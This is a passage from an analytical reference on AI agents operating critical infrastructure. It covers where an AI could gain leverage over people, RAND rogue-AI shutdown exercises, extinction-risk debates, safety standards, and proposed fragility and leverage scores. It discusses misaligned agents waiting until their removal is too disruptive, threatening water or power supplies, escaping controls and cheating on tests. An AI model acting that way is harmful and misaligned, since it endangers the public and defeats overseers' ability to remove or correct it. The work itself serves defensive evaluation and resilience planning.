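Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They consider disempowerment permanent only when no realistic way back remains. They also argue that a person who supervises an AI needs usable evidence, enough time, the authority to step in, and a means of changing the outcome. An operator with no substitute for the AI may have the evidence, time, and authority but no means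 of changing the outcome.

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict and resistance. He finds feedback in Kulveit's account that makes the risks worse, but none that slows them. That is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and whether governments, markets and culture would correct one another. They answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence policy and public opinion.

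Still, people do react to visible failures. Texas passed a law within months of its 2021 blackout, and Braham disconnected its waterworks from the internet within days of the attack. But a utility that slowly loses its last experienced operators while the water keeps running gets no such warning, so Jedlička's objection is weakest when dependence grows without a visible failure.

### How the five systems compare

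No published study seems to compare these systems as sources of leverage, so the entries below are judgements. The numbers of operators are approximate.

| System | How soon its loss hurts people | Main substitutes | Separate operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Seconds to hours | Backup generators, often for about three days | Few: one control room may balance a whole state or country |
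| Drinking water | Half a day to two days | Stored water, manual operation, deliveries | Many: about 50,000 community systems in the United States |
| Logistics | A day for some fresh food, weeks for many other goods | Rival chains, paper orders | Few: a handful of chains dominate many countries |
| Refrigeration | Hours in homes, weeks in a full frozen warehouse | Dry and tinned food, moving stock | Very many |
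| Nitrogen fertilizer | Months | Stocks, other producers | Hundreds of plants worldwide |

Electricity offers the most potential leverage because its loss hurts people quickly, it has few substitutes on a large scale, and a small number of control rooms manage it. But a grid can collapse in less than half a minute, too fast for anyone to call it off, so a threat would have to work before an agent caused the collapse.

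A threat to stop fertilizer production would be weak except shortly before planting, because people would otherwise have months to find other suppliers or plan for a smaller harvest. Control of refrigeration gives an AI little leverage over a whole population, but a great deal over people who depend on refrigerated medicines.

AI would have the most leverage over people if it controlled the power grid, but it has less authority there than anywhere else, since language models in grid control rooms still only advise. Any plan to let AI agents control the grid therefore deserves close scrutiny, even if the agents have performed well elsewhere.

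### Exercises and plans for removing a rogue AI

The research organisation RAND has tested how US officials might respond if AI agents got out of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise, starting in spring 2025. In total, 50 players took the roles of the president's senior security advisers. About a third were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

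In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack, were spreading around the world, and had begun to take over factories.

Players in all four runs doubted that the United States could shut down the affected machinery on a wide scale. They wanted ways to shut down only the most dangerous systems, and a list of which infrastructure to disconnect first. They also asked what side effects the emergency measures would have, and wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. Many of the machines would belong to private companies or come from foreign manufacturers, so the government could not shut them all down by itself.

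Uncertainty about the attacker made the choice harder. Players wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but they wanted China's help with containment if the attacker was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. In two runs, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that this could wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

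The exercise provides no evidence of how likely such a crisis is, because the designers wrote the spread of the agents into the scenario. It also tested leverage only in part, because the agents did not communicate at all and the players never had to decide whether to give in to demands. The players held back partly because a shutdown would be costly and difficult, and those obstacles can protect an AI even if it has not threatened anyone.

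The players' ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report on the exercises, examines drastic measures of this kind in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The paper considers three that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide.

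| Measure | Harm to people | Main doubt about whether it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Massive damage to power and other infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | The AI's hardware might survive |
| Shutting down the internet | Severe disruption of infrastructure, finance and public safety | The AI might find other routes, and a shutdown would only contain it |
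| Releasing specialised AI programs against it | Probably less direct damage, but people could lose control of these programs too | The technology is speculative |

According to Vermeer, a pulse attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI's ability to threaten people more than it hurt people's ability to respond. The same test applies to any shutdown. A society that can manage without the internet for a month could use measures that would ruin a society that can't manage without it for a week. Vermeer concludes that current tools are unlikely to work reliably, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most.

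These conclusions apply only to the worst case. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, and thinks they would probably be better wherever authorities know the target. If an agent that runs a waterworks operates from one known data centre, switching it off may be technically easy. The harm from doing so depends almost entirely on how well the waterworks can manage without the agent.

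Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would require extreme sacrifice from those in which it would be impossible. Leverage matters mainly in the first kind, where people still have a choice and preparation can reduce the sacrifice. Gruetzemacher's paper and the two from RAND all favour more resilience, but their agreement is weaker support than three independent studies would provide, because Vermeer worked on both RAND papers and Gruetzemacher reviewed the second.

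### What AI systems need from people

AI systems also depend on infrastructure, which limits what they could threaten. They run on chips that need electricity, cooling, network connections and repairs, and people still provide most of this. An agent that blacked out the country where it runs would lose its own data centres once their generators ran out of fuel. If large transformers were damaged, replacements might take a year or more to arrive.

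AI systems also depend on infrastructure, but less than people do. People can survive for only a few days without water, while a copy of an AI model can sit on a disk without power for years and still work if someone restarts it. An AI might also need only a few data centres with their own power stations, which is far less infrastructure than tens of millions of people need. An agent running in one country could threaten another country's water supply without risking its own electricity.

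AI's need for human labour also protects people. AI systems need people to make chips, replace failed parts and deliver fuel, and these jobs rely on supply chains in many countries. An agent that caused a lasting worldwide collapse would therefore probably destroy itself, unless robots had taken over most of this work. That risk might not stop an agent with no interest in its own survival, and it hardly protects people from a short threat against one region. The protection will also weaken as machines take over more of the driving, building and repair.

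### Thousands of operators, and access that nobody granted

Many separate utilities supply water, so if an agent controlled one, the others would keep working and neighbours could send tankers. Most infrastructure has some protection of this kind. But the number of operators is a poor measure of this protection if many of them use the same model, as the ammonia plants that license KBR's technology might one day. The number of independent models, vendors and ways to take back control is a better measure.

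A threat to one city's water might also work. A national government could give in to protect a million people, even if the rest of the country had plenty of water.

An open threat would be very risky for the agent, because it would show everyone that the agent was misaligned. Other operators using the same model would then have a strong reason to remove it, even if that caused considerable disruption. This makes threats less likely while removal is still practical. But the same risk would give an agent that plans ahead a reason to stay useful and wait until removal became too disruptive. A long period without threats is therefore weak evidence that an AI has no leverage.

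An agent might also gain access that nobody gave it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos, a security vendor, tested how often ten AI models could produce a complete plan for an attack on industrial systems. Three succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. A plan is a long way from a successful attack. Frenos did not name the models, and alarming results help a security vendor gain customers.

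Unlike an agent that people have come to rely on, an intruder provides no services that people need. To gain leverage, it would have to lock people out of their own equipment or threaten to damage it, as criminals do with ransomware. Norsk Hydro, which could keep producing by hand, refused to pay its attackers. Preparing to work by hand lowers S against both kinds of agent, though it would help little against an intruder that could wreck equipment before anyone noticed.

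### Why extinction would take much more

Even strong leverage would be far from enough to kill everyone. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon studied whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Vermeer sums up their finding in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, writing that this would be very hard but not completely impossible. Even a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species.

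The team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support after society collapsed. Leverage over water or electricity might help it gain that control and persuade people to help, because people might cooperate to keep their supply, but it would not give the AI the aim or enable it to operate without human support.

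*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a response from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI could take control without killing everyone first. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population. The Netherlands then surrendered. The group argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

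The example shows that a small amount of violence can be enough to bring about a surrender when people expect much more to follow, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens. German troops had already invaded the Netherlands. In the following year, bombing killed more than 40,000 people in Britain, a share of the population about seven times as large as in the Dutch case, and Britain did not surrender.

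The Observatory is right that taking control requires much less than killing everyone, so RAND's result does not rule out a loss of control. But the argument that control would lead to extinction assumes the control lasts. Leverage over a necessity tends to weaken as people find substitutes. To keep it, an AI would have to stop people everywhere from digging wells, repairing pumps and rebuilding their own power supplies, which would take far more than running the systems they depend on now.

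## What current tests and rules ask of AI that operates infrastructure

A water utility can't tell from an AI agent's good record alone whether the agent is safe to depend on, so it needs tests it can run before relying on the agent. Existing tests each leave out part of the problem. Safety engineers estimate how often protective equipment will fail, but their methods assume the equipment has no aims of its own. AI developers test how general models behave, but mostly on tasks that don't involve operating physical equipment. Some researchers put AI agents in charge of simulated plants, but they study how well the agents handle faults, not what a misaligned agent would do.

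### Integrity levels for safety equipment

Under the international standard IEC 61508, engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how reliably it works. A safety function detects a dangerous condition and makes the equipment safe. For example, a cut-out closes the chlorine feed when the dose is too high. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed.

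| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 30,000 |

The last column shows how many independent trials without a failure would support the easier end of each range with 95 percent confidence. Engineers rarely run that many, and usually calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts instead.

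Suppose the chlorine cut-out develops hidden faults at a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and staff test it every T hours. A fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the probability of failure is about

λT / 2

Testing the cut-out once a year makes T 8,760 hours and the probability 0.0088, which is within SIL 2. Testing it every two years raises the probability to 0.0175, which lowers the cut-out to SIL 1. To qualify for either level, the cut-out must also meet the standard's rules for design and software development.

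If something pushes the dose too high once every five years, an overdose gets past the annually tested cut-out about once every 570 years. If an AI agent takes over the dosing and pushes the dose too high once every two years, an overdose gets past the same cut-out about once every 230 years.

This calculation works for parts that fail at random and at a steady rate. A learned model instead makes mistakes on particular kinds of input, and every copy is likely to make the same ones. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often those inputs occur, and can change when the river floods or the supplier updates the model. A general model can also take actions nobody anticipated, so engineers cannot list every possible failure in advance.

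Trials could in principle replace the calculation. But they would have to resemble the emergencies the plant will face, and staff would have to repeat them after each update. Staff would also learn little from them about an agent that can tell a trial from a real emergency.

Safety certification can be limited to the equipment around an AI. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes a 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC that covers the use of conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. The required integrity level then applies to a safety function, such as an automatic cut-out, so the AI itself doesn't need one. This protects people only from dangers that engineers foresaw. For example, a cut-out that prevents chlorine overdoses would not help when there is too little chlorine, which was the problem in the Walkerton outbreak.

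### What AI developers count as severe harm

Developers' safety frameworks mostly address much larger disasters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers infrastructure mainly under its cybersecurity category, which includes models that could attack well-defended systems.

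California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the model must have done something on a short list, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the control of its developer or user.

Most of the failures described in earlier sections would not meet these definitions. The Iberian blackout probably killed fewer than 300 people in Spain. In Walkerton seven people died, and enough may have been seriously ill to reach California's threshold. But the law's definition would probably not cover an authorised agent that set the wrong chlorine dose, because the agent would not have attacked anyone or evaded anyone's control. The high thresholds make some sense for developers, who have to decide when a general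 model needs more safeguards and cannot know which waterworks will use it, but they leave the utility to deal with smaller failures.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety lab Apollo Research, noted that developers base their thresholds on different proxy measures. Anthropic asked whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and Google DeepMind asked whether it had sped up AI development. Stix and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for events serious enough to matter nationally and call smaller ones "deviations", a category that would probably include an outbreak the size of Walkerton's.

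### How often models cheat

Developers and outside testers also study what models do when they have a chance to misbehave. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in early December, reports how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios in the company's own tests. In these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, compared with 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

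These figures show that the choice of model matters a great deal. But a utility can't treat 0.8 percent as a failure rate of 1 in 125 and look up an integrity level, because nobody knows how often similar temptations would arise in a working plant. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

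### AI agents in charge of simulated chemical plants

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested AI agents on a simulated acetone plant with 22 alarms and 11 safety functions that the agents could not bypass. Each of the 20 scenarios had one or more faults, such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. When GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B ran the agents and a validator checked each action first, the plant stopped in five to eight.

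The type of check mattered most for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops with no check, 7 when fixed rules decided which actions were allowed, and 15 when a language model judged the actions. In four scenarios with lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action that could have saved production.

The 18 stops are a weak baseline because they show what happens when nobody responds. Human operators would also have switched on a spare pump. A related benchmark, *ADMITBench* (2026), tests whether a model's industrial advice is admissible, and warns that real use needs a site-specific safety review and approval from someone accountable.

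*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* makes a stronger comparison. Its simulated plant ran for 48 hours at a time under several kinds of supervision. The same 39 episodes occurred under each kind, and the right response to 15 of them was to do nothing.

| Supervision | Trips (automatic shutdowns) in 39 episodes | Needless interventions in 15 | Average output, m³ |
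|---|---|---|---|
| Basic conventional control | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Nine fixed alarm rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

The language models were much safer than basic control but no safer than full conventional control, which also produced more. They were better than the fixed rules at finding the cause of a fault. Sonnet 5 at high effort reached a correct diagnosis and kept it in 22 episodes, compared with three for the rules.

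The models' main weakness was intervening unnecessarily. They were instructed to leave disturbances alone if the plant would correct itself, but they intervened in 40 of the 60 episodes that needed no action. In one of these, GLM-5.2 made five changes that caused the plant's liquid levels to swing slowly until one vessel drained and the plant shut down automatically. A simulation run before each change covered the next six hours and showed no problem, but the shutdown came about twelve hours after the first change. A check on single actions could miss similar slow damage at a waterworks, where filters clog over days.

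The simulator that screened the actions also used the plant's exact state and the coming disturbance. In a real plant, screening would have to rely on noisy sensors and an imperfect model, so the agents would probably do worse.

### Simulated sewers, water networks and grids

In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents control of seven pumps in a simulated sewer system based on a city in eastern China. The agents read official weather warnings and started pumping before the rain arrived, while under the city's existing rules pumping started only after the water rose. Across ten real storms run in the simulation, flooding and sewer overflows totalled about 1.17 million cubic metres under the existing rules and 264,000 with the agents.

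A mathematical planner given the state of the whole network did better still, at 172,000 cubic metres, but no real utility has that much information. The study did not test a simple rule that starts the pumps when a warning arrives. Such a rule would be easier to certify, and much of the agents' advantage might have come from the warnings.

*WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a drinking water system in which GPT-4o forecasts demand from descriptions of local events, and a separate learned controller sets the pumps and valves. The researchers decided against letting a language model control the equipment directly, arguing that it might choose impossible or unsafe actions, produce poor solutions and respond too slowly.

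On a simulated network with 97 nodes, the best version of the controller used far less energy than fixed rules and kept pressure closer to the target on average. But pressure fell below the minimum 15 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent under the fixed rules. The fixed rules kept low pressure rare, but they also left pressure above the maximum 93 percent of the time. Because low pressure risks contamination, a utility that looked only at average error could choose the controller that is worse for health.

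Agents do very well on grid calculations. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested them on 41 kinds of engineering problem, such as choosing relay settings or scheduling generators, and used a program to check their answers against physical limits. Agents running GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5 each met all the limits in 40 of the 41 published problems and in all 41 new ones. Smaller models made serious errors, including a fault current a thousand times too small. The agents also exposed a mistake in the checking program, which marked an answer wrong when three agents had all given it correctly.

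These were single problems on very small networks. *Grid-Agent* (2025) tested six language models on fixing faults in simulated grids. Their success rates varied widely, with Gemini 2.5 Flash reaching 100 percent. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests more of an engineer's work, since agents must choose tools and run simulations to find pairs of failures that would overload a test grid. This is still a study done in advance, without the time pressure of a control room.

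None of these simulations gives an agent a goal that conflicts with the operator's, so they provide evidence about fragility but almost none about leverage.

### Official guidance and law

In joint principles published in December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, partly because the models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies do not rule out AI in ordinary control, but advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop. Setting a chlorine dose is both ordinary control and a safety decision, so a water utility and its supplier could reasonably disagree about which advice applies.

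The principles ask utilities for several practical steps:

- List every AI component and everything that relies on it.
- Set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Secure the right to switch off AI features in purchased equipment.
- Send data out to the AI where possible, instead of giving it lasting access to the control network.

CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly cover office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for infrastructure. CISA's principles are voluntary.

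The European Union's AI Act will be binding. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that it treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. The Act allows fully automated operation, but people must be able to oversee the system and, where relevant, the system must have built-in limits that it cannot override. Users must keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign trained people with the authority to step in. A two-person utility would struggle to keep such a person available day and night.

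It is less clear whether the Act covers an agent that sets the chlorine dose. The Act's definition of a safety component includes anything whose failure endangers people's health, which would cover the agent. But the preamble to the 2024 text describes safety components in infrastructure as protective parts that the system can function without. That might exclude the agent, because a waterworks can hardly function without dosing.

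The EU had planned to apply its high-risk AI rules to infrastructure from August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until the rules apply, a European utility can install a high-risk AI system without meeting them.

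Grid operators already follow stricter rules, though most were not written for AI. In North America, NERC requires certified human operators in key control-room positions. An AI agent can't hold the certificate, so someone who does must remain responsible. NERC's cybersecurity standards apply to computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that plans maintenance a day ahead might therefore not be covered, even though a bad plan could contribute to a blackout. In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It covers governance, risk and staff skills but adds no legal duties.

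### Limiting what the agent can reach

Stix and colleagues point out that researchers do not yet agree on which abilities would let an AI escape human control. They suggest limiting three things that operators can decide: the AI's deployment context (the task and the place), its affordances (its tools and connections) and its permissions (what it may do with them). They count critical infrastructure as a high-stakes context because failures there can be severe and can spread before people can respond.

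A water utility would check each of the agent's connections and remove any that the task does not need. An agent that sets the chlorine dose needs only a few sensor readings and access to one set point, not email, the internet or the cut-out. Its permissions might let it change the dose only within a narrow range and by a small amount each hour. The utility would also work out how a mistake could spread, for instance to a hospital that uses the water for dialysis.

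Limiting an agent's access takes fewer resources than most safety measures and doesn't require knowing the agent's goals. But Stix and colleagues acknowledge that limits make an agent less useful, so there will be pressure to loosen them, and that more capable systems might persuade staff to do so. Limits on access also do little to reduce dependence, since even an agent that controls only a single set point can be hard to remove.

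### Looking for unsafe actions

Older methods of hazard analysis look mainly for broken parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which can also find accidents in which every part works as intended. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Next they ask how each control action could become unsafe, and finally why that might happen.

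The table applies the four types of unsafe action to a waterworks. The examples are this reference's own.

| Problem | Agent raises the chlorine dose | Staff stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The river gets dirtier but the dose stays low | Staff keep a faulty agent because they cannot set doses by hand |
| Present when not needed | A sensor reads too low and the agent overdoses | A false alarm removes a working agent during a flood |
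| Wrong time | The dose rises after the dirty water has passed | Staff act after bad water has reached the tower |
| Wrong duration | The dose stays high after the river clears | Staff restart the agent before finding the fault |

The top right cell is an example of leverage. Barrett and colleagues list dependence on AI because of its high value as one cause of losing control, so an analyst using their method would have to ask whether staff depend on the agent too much to stop it. They also describe an AI that obeys commands only when they do not interfere with its goals. A utility that took this seriously would need a stop switch that works without the agent's cooperation.

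The method takes skilled staff time that a small utility does not have, though a supplier or a state agency could analyse a standard design once for many towns. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that it finds every hazard or that it is better than other methods. They analysed only a simple arrangement with a human controller and left out interactions between several AI agents. The method also lists hazards without rating their importance, which a utility with little money would need to know.

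### Matching human oversight to the task

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes of oversight. In the most automated, the AI acts without routine human involvement, which they consider suitable for tasks such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds. In "human-on-the-loop" operation, a person watches and can take over. In "human-in-the-loop" operation, the AI cannot act until a person approves. With a "human in command", people set the goals and limits, as they should in a crisis.

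For water systems, one review of earlier work and official standards recommends human-on-the-loop oversight for routine inspection and human-in-the-loop approval for interventions that affect safety or continuity of service. Its examples are robots that inspect pipes, tunnels and dams, so applying the recommendations to water treatment takes some interpretation. Nobody has tested them at a plant.

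Applying the approval rule to every chlorine dose would be unworkable for a utility. K-water's models change settings every one to five minutes, so someone would have to approve 288 to 1,440 changes a day for each setting. A more practical rule would let the AI adjust the dose within fixed limits while someone watches, and require approval to change the limits, switch to a new water source or restart after a fault.

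During a flood or a chemical spill, staff would have to decide for themselves how to treat the water, or whether to supply it at all, rather than just approve what the AI proposes. They would therefore need regular practice making these decisions without the AI.

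## How to weight dependencies in a safety evaluation

Examining an AI agent properly takes skilled staff, so a regulator responsible for hundreds of utilities has to decide which agents to examine first. Engineers at nuclear power stations have the same problem with thousands of valves, pumps and relays. They rank each part by how much its failure would change the risk, and much of that method also works for AI agents.

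### How engineers rank parts

Let Q be the probability that a whole system fails. The Birnbaum importance of a part, which Zygmund Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is a difference:

Birnbaum importance = Q(part failed) − Q(part working)

Risk achievement worth (RAW) is a ratio:

RAW = Q(part failed) / Q(now)

A risk achievement worth (RAW) of 1 means that a part's failure doesn't change the overall risk. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined RAW in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, to show which features of a plant most need reliable upkeep.

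Suppose a pumping station needs a pump and electricity from either the grid or a backup generator. In this invented example, the pump has a 0.2 percent chance of failing when needed, the grid 1 percent and the generator 10 percent. The station then fails with probability 1 − 0.998 × (1 − 0.01 × 0.1), or about 0.3 percent.

| Part | Q if it has failed | Q if it works | Birnbaum importance | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
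| Pump | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 334 |
| Grid | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 34 |
| Generator | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 4 |

The grid's importance of 0.1 comes from the generator's 10 percent chance of failure. Making the grid more reliable would not change that importance, but a generator that failed only 1 percent of the time would reduce it to 0.01. Rausand explains in *Component Importance* that Birnbaum's measure does not depend on the part's own reliability. The measure therefore suits an AI agent, because nobody knows how often the agent will fail, but a utility can find out how well it would manage without the agent.

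RAW depends on the part's own reliability, since that affects the present risk. If the grid's chance of failure fell to 0.1 percent, its RAW would rise from 34 to 48, although losing it would be no worse. If two AI agents differed only in reliability, a ranking by RAW would put the more reliable one higher. RAW is still a good way to show a utility how much of its present safety depends on one part, but the scores below use differences in risk instead.

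### Why an agent needs two scores

*Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) applies such measures to human actions as well as equipment, so the part need not be a machine. But it is less clear what "failed" means for an agent. A failed pump doesn't pump, whereas an agent may stop working or may keep running and send wrong commands. It may also do its job perfectly while its operators have good reason to remove it, for instance because the same model has deceived people elsewhere.

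This reference therefore proposes replacing the probability Q with the harm to people, H, and calculating two differences:

fragility score = H(agent fails or acts wrongly) − H(agent works)

leverage score = H(people remove the agent) − H(agent works)

H is the unmet need from the first section's formula, multiplied by the number of people affected, which gives person-days of lost supply.

Adding the two scores together would hide what the utility needs to do. An automatic cut-out on the chlorine feed lowers the fragility score but doesn't make the agent any easier to remove. Practice at manual operation does, though it doesn't prevent an overdose.

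Multiplying the fragility score by the chance of failure gives the expected harm, much as Rausand multiplies Birnbaum importance by a part's chance of failure to find how much a perfect part would reduce the risk. The leverage score should not be multiplied this way, because making an agent more reliable does not make it easier to give up. A dependency with a high fragility score needs more testing with faults and bad data, while one with a high leverage score needs closer examination of whether the agent is misaligned, and a better fallback in case the examination misses something.

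*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) presents a related scheme for finance, which sorts the AI systems that firms use by how critical they are and how easily the firm could continue without them. The most serious tier is for critical services with no workable fallback. The two criteria resemble fragility and leverage, but the categories are qualitative, and Shelby addresses AI that degrades or becomes unavailable, not misaligned agents.

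*Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent's impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that a person approves every action. Neither score measures how well staff could work without the agent. An agent that prepares every switching plan for a grid would get the lowest autonomy score if an operator signed each plan, even if the operators could no longer write one themselves.

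### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A water utility serves 500,000 people, and an AI agent runs its pumps and chemical dosing. If staff remove the agent, they need four days to restore conventional automation (R = 4). The towers hold one day's supply (B = 1).

At first, staff can keep up three quarters of the supply by hand, so m = 0.75:

U = max(0, 0.25 × 4 − 1) = 0

Nobody goes without water, and the leverage score is zero. Two years later, the most experienced operators have retired and the others rarely practise, so m has fallen to 0.25:

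U = max(0, 0.75 × 4 − 1) = 2 days

For 500,000 people, that is a leverage score of 1,000,000 person-days, up from zero, although the agent's model, settings and good record haven't changed. A developer therefore can't calculate this score by testing the model alone, and the utility has to recalculate it whenever its staff or stocks change.

The starting point also had less margin than its score of zero suggests. At m = 0.75 the stock is only just large enough, and each percentage point lost below that adds 20,000 person-days to the score.

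For the fragility score, suppose the agent adds far too much chlorine. Staff notice before anyone drinks the water, but they have to drain the towers, so B = 0.

| Manual fallback (m) | Leverage score: staff remove the agent | Fragility score: the agent first spoils the stored water |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 500,000 person-days |
| 0.25 | 1,000,000 person-days | 1,500,000 person-days |

In the second row, a second day of storage would halve the leverage score but would not help with an overdose, because staff would have to drain the extra water too. A cut-out that always stopped an overdose would lower the fragility score to 1,000,000 person-days, but no further, because the agent might still break down and leave staff to run the plant by hand.

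Person-days are a crude unit because two days without water for a million people count the same as 200 days for 10,000, though the longer outage would be far deadlier. They also leave out water that keeps flowing but makes people ill, as in Walkerton and Milwaukee. A utility would need a second figure for that, such as the number of people supplied with unsafe water multiplied by the days until someone notices.

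### When ten utilities share a model

Engineers often protect a system by installing several copies of a part. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that a common-cause failure can defeat this protection, and that the nuclear industry has had guidance on modelling such failures since 1975. The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures has a shared cause, and that the rest are independent. If each part fails with probability q, the chance that all n of them fail together is about

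βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

As another invented example, suppose each of ten utilities has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If a tenth of each utility's failures come from a shared AI model and hit all ten at once, β is 0.1 and the chance is about 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001.

| Number of utilities | All fail, independent | All fail, β = 0.1 |
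|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0010 |

An event with a 0.001 chance of happening each month happens about once every 83 years on average. Adding utilities beyond the second gives almost no extra protection against all of them failing.

The average number of failures per month is the same in both cases, but neighbours can help only when a utility fails alone. Suppose each of the ten serves 500,000 people and has the stock and repair time from the example above. A utility that fails alone can borrow operators from the other nine and reach m = 0.75, so nobody goes short. If all ten fail together, none has operators to lend, m is 0.25 everywhere, and 5 million people each lose two days' supply. That is a loss of 10 million person-days, and because it has a 0.001 chance of happening each month, the average loss is 10,000 person-days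 a month.

Leverage grows in the same way. If one utility finds that its agent is misaligned, all ten may want to remove theirs. Each utility's leverage score is zero as long as it can borrow staff, so the ten separate scores add up to zero, but the score for removing all ten agents at once is 10 million person-days.

An evaluator should therefore also score the whole group of systems that could fail together as if it were one part. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already groups parts that could fail from one cause, usually because they share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. It has also considered how to treat such failures across reactor units. For AI agents, the obvious shared features to add are the model and its version.

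PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide from a software company, notes that the model assumes every part in the group fails when the common cause occurs. But a flaw in an AI model that appears only when river water is muddy might affect only the three of ten utilities whose rivers have flooded. The beta factor also covers only shared weaknesses. Sienicki and Sienicki separate these from disruption that spreads from one service to another, and point out that simultaneous failures do not by themselves show that one caused the next. A power cut that stops ten waterworks therefore belongs in the kind of dependency model that engineers used after the Texas blackout rather than in β.

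### Whether different models fail independently

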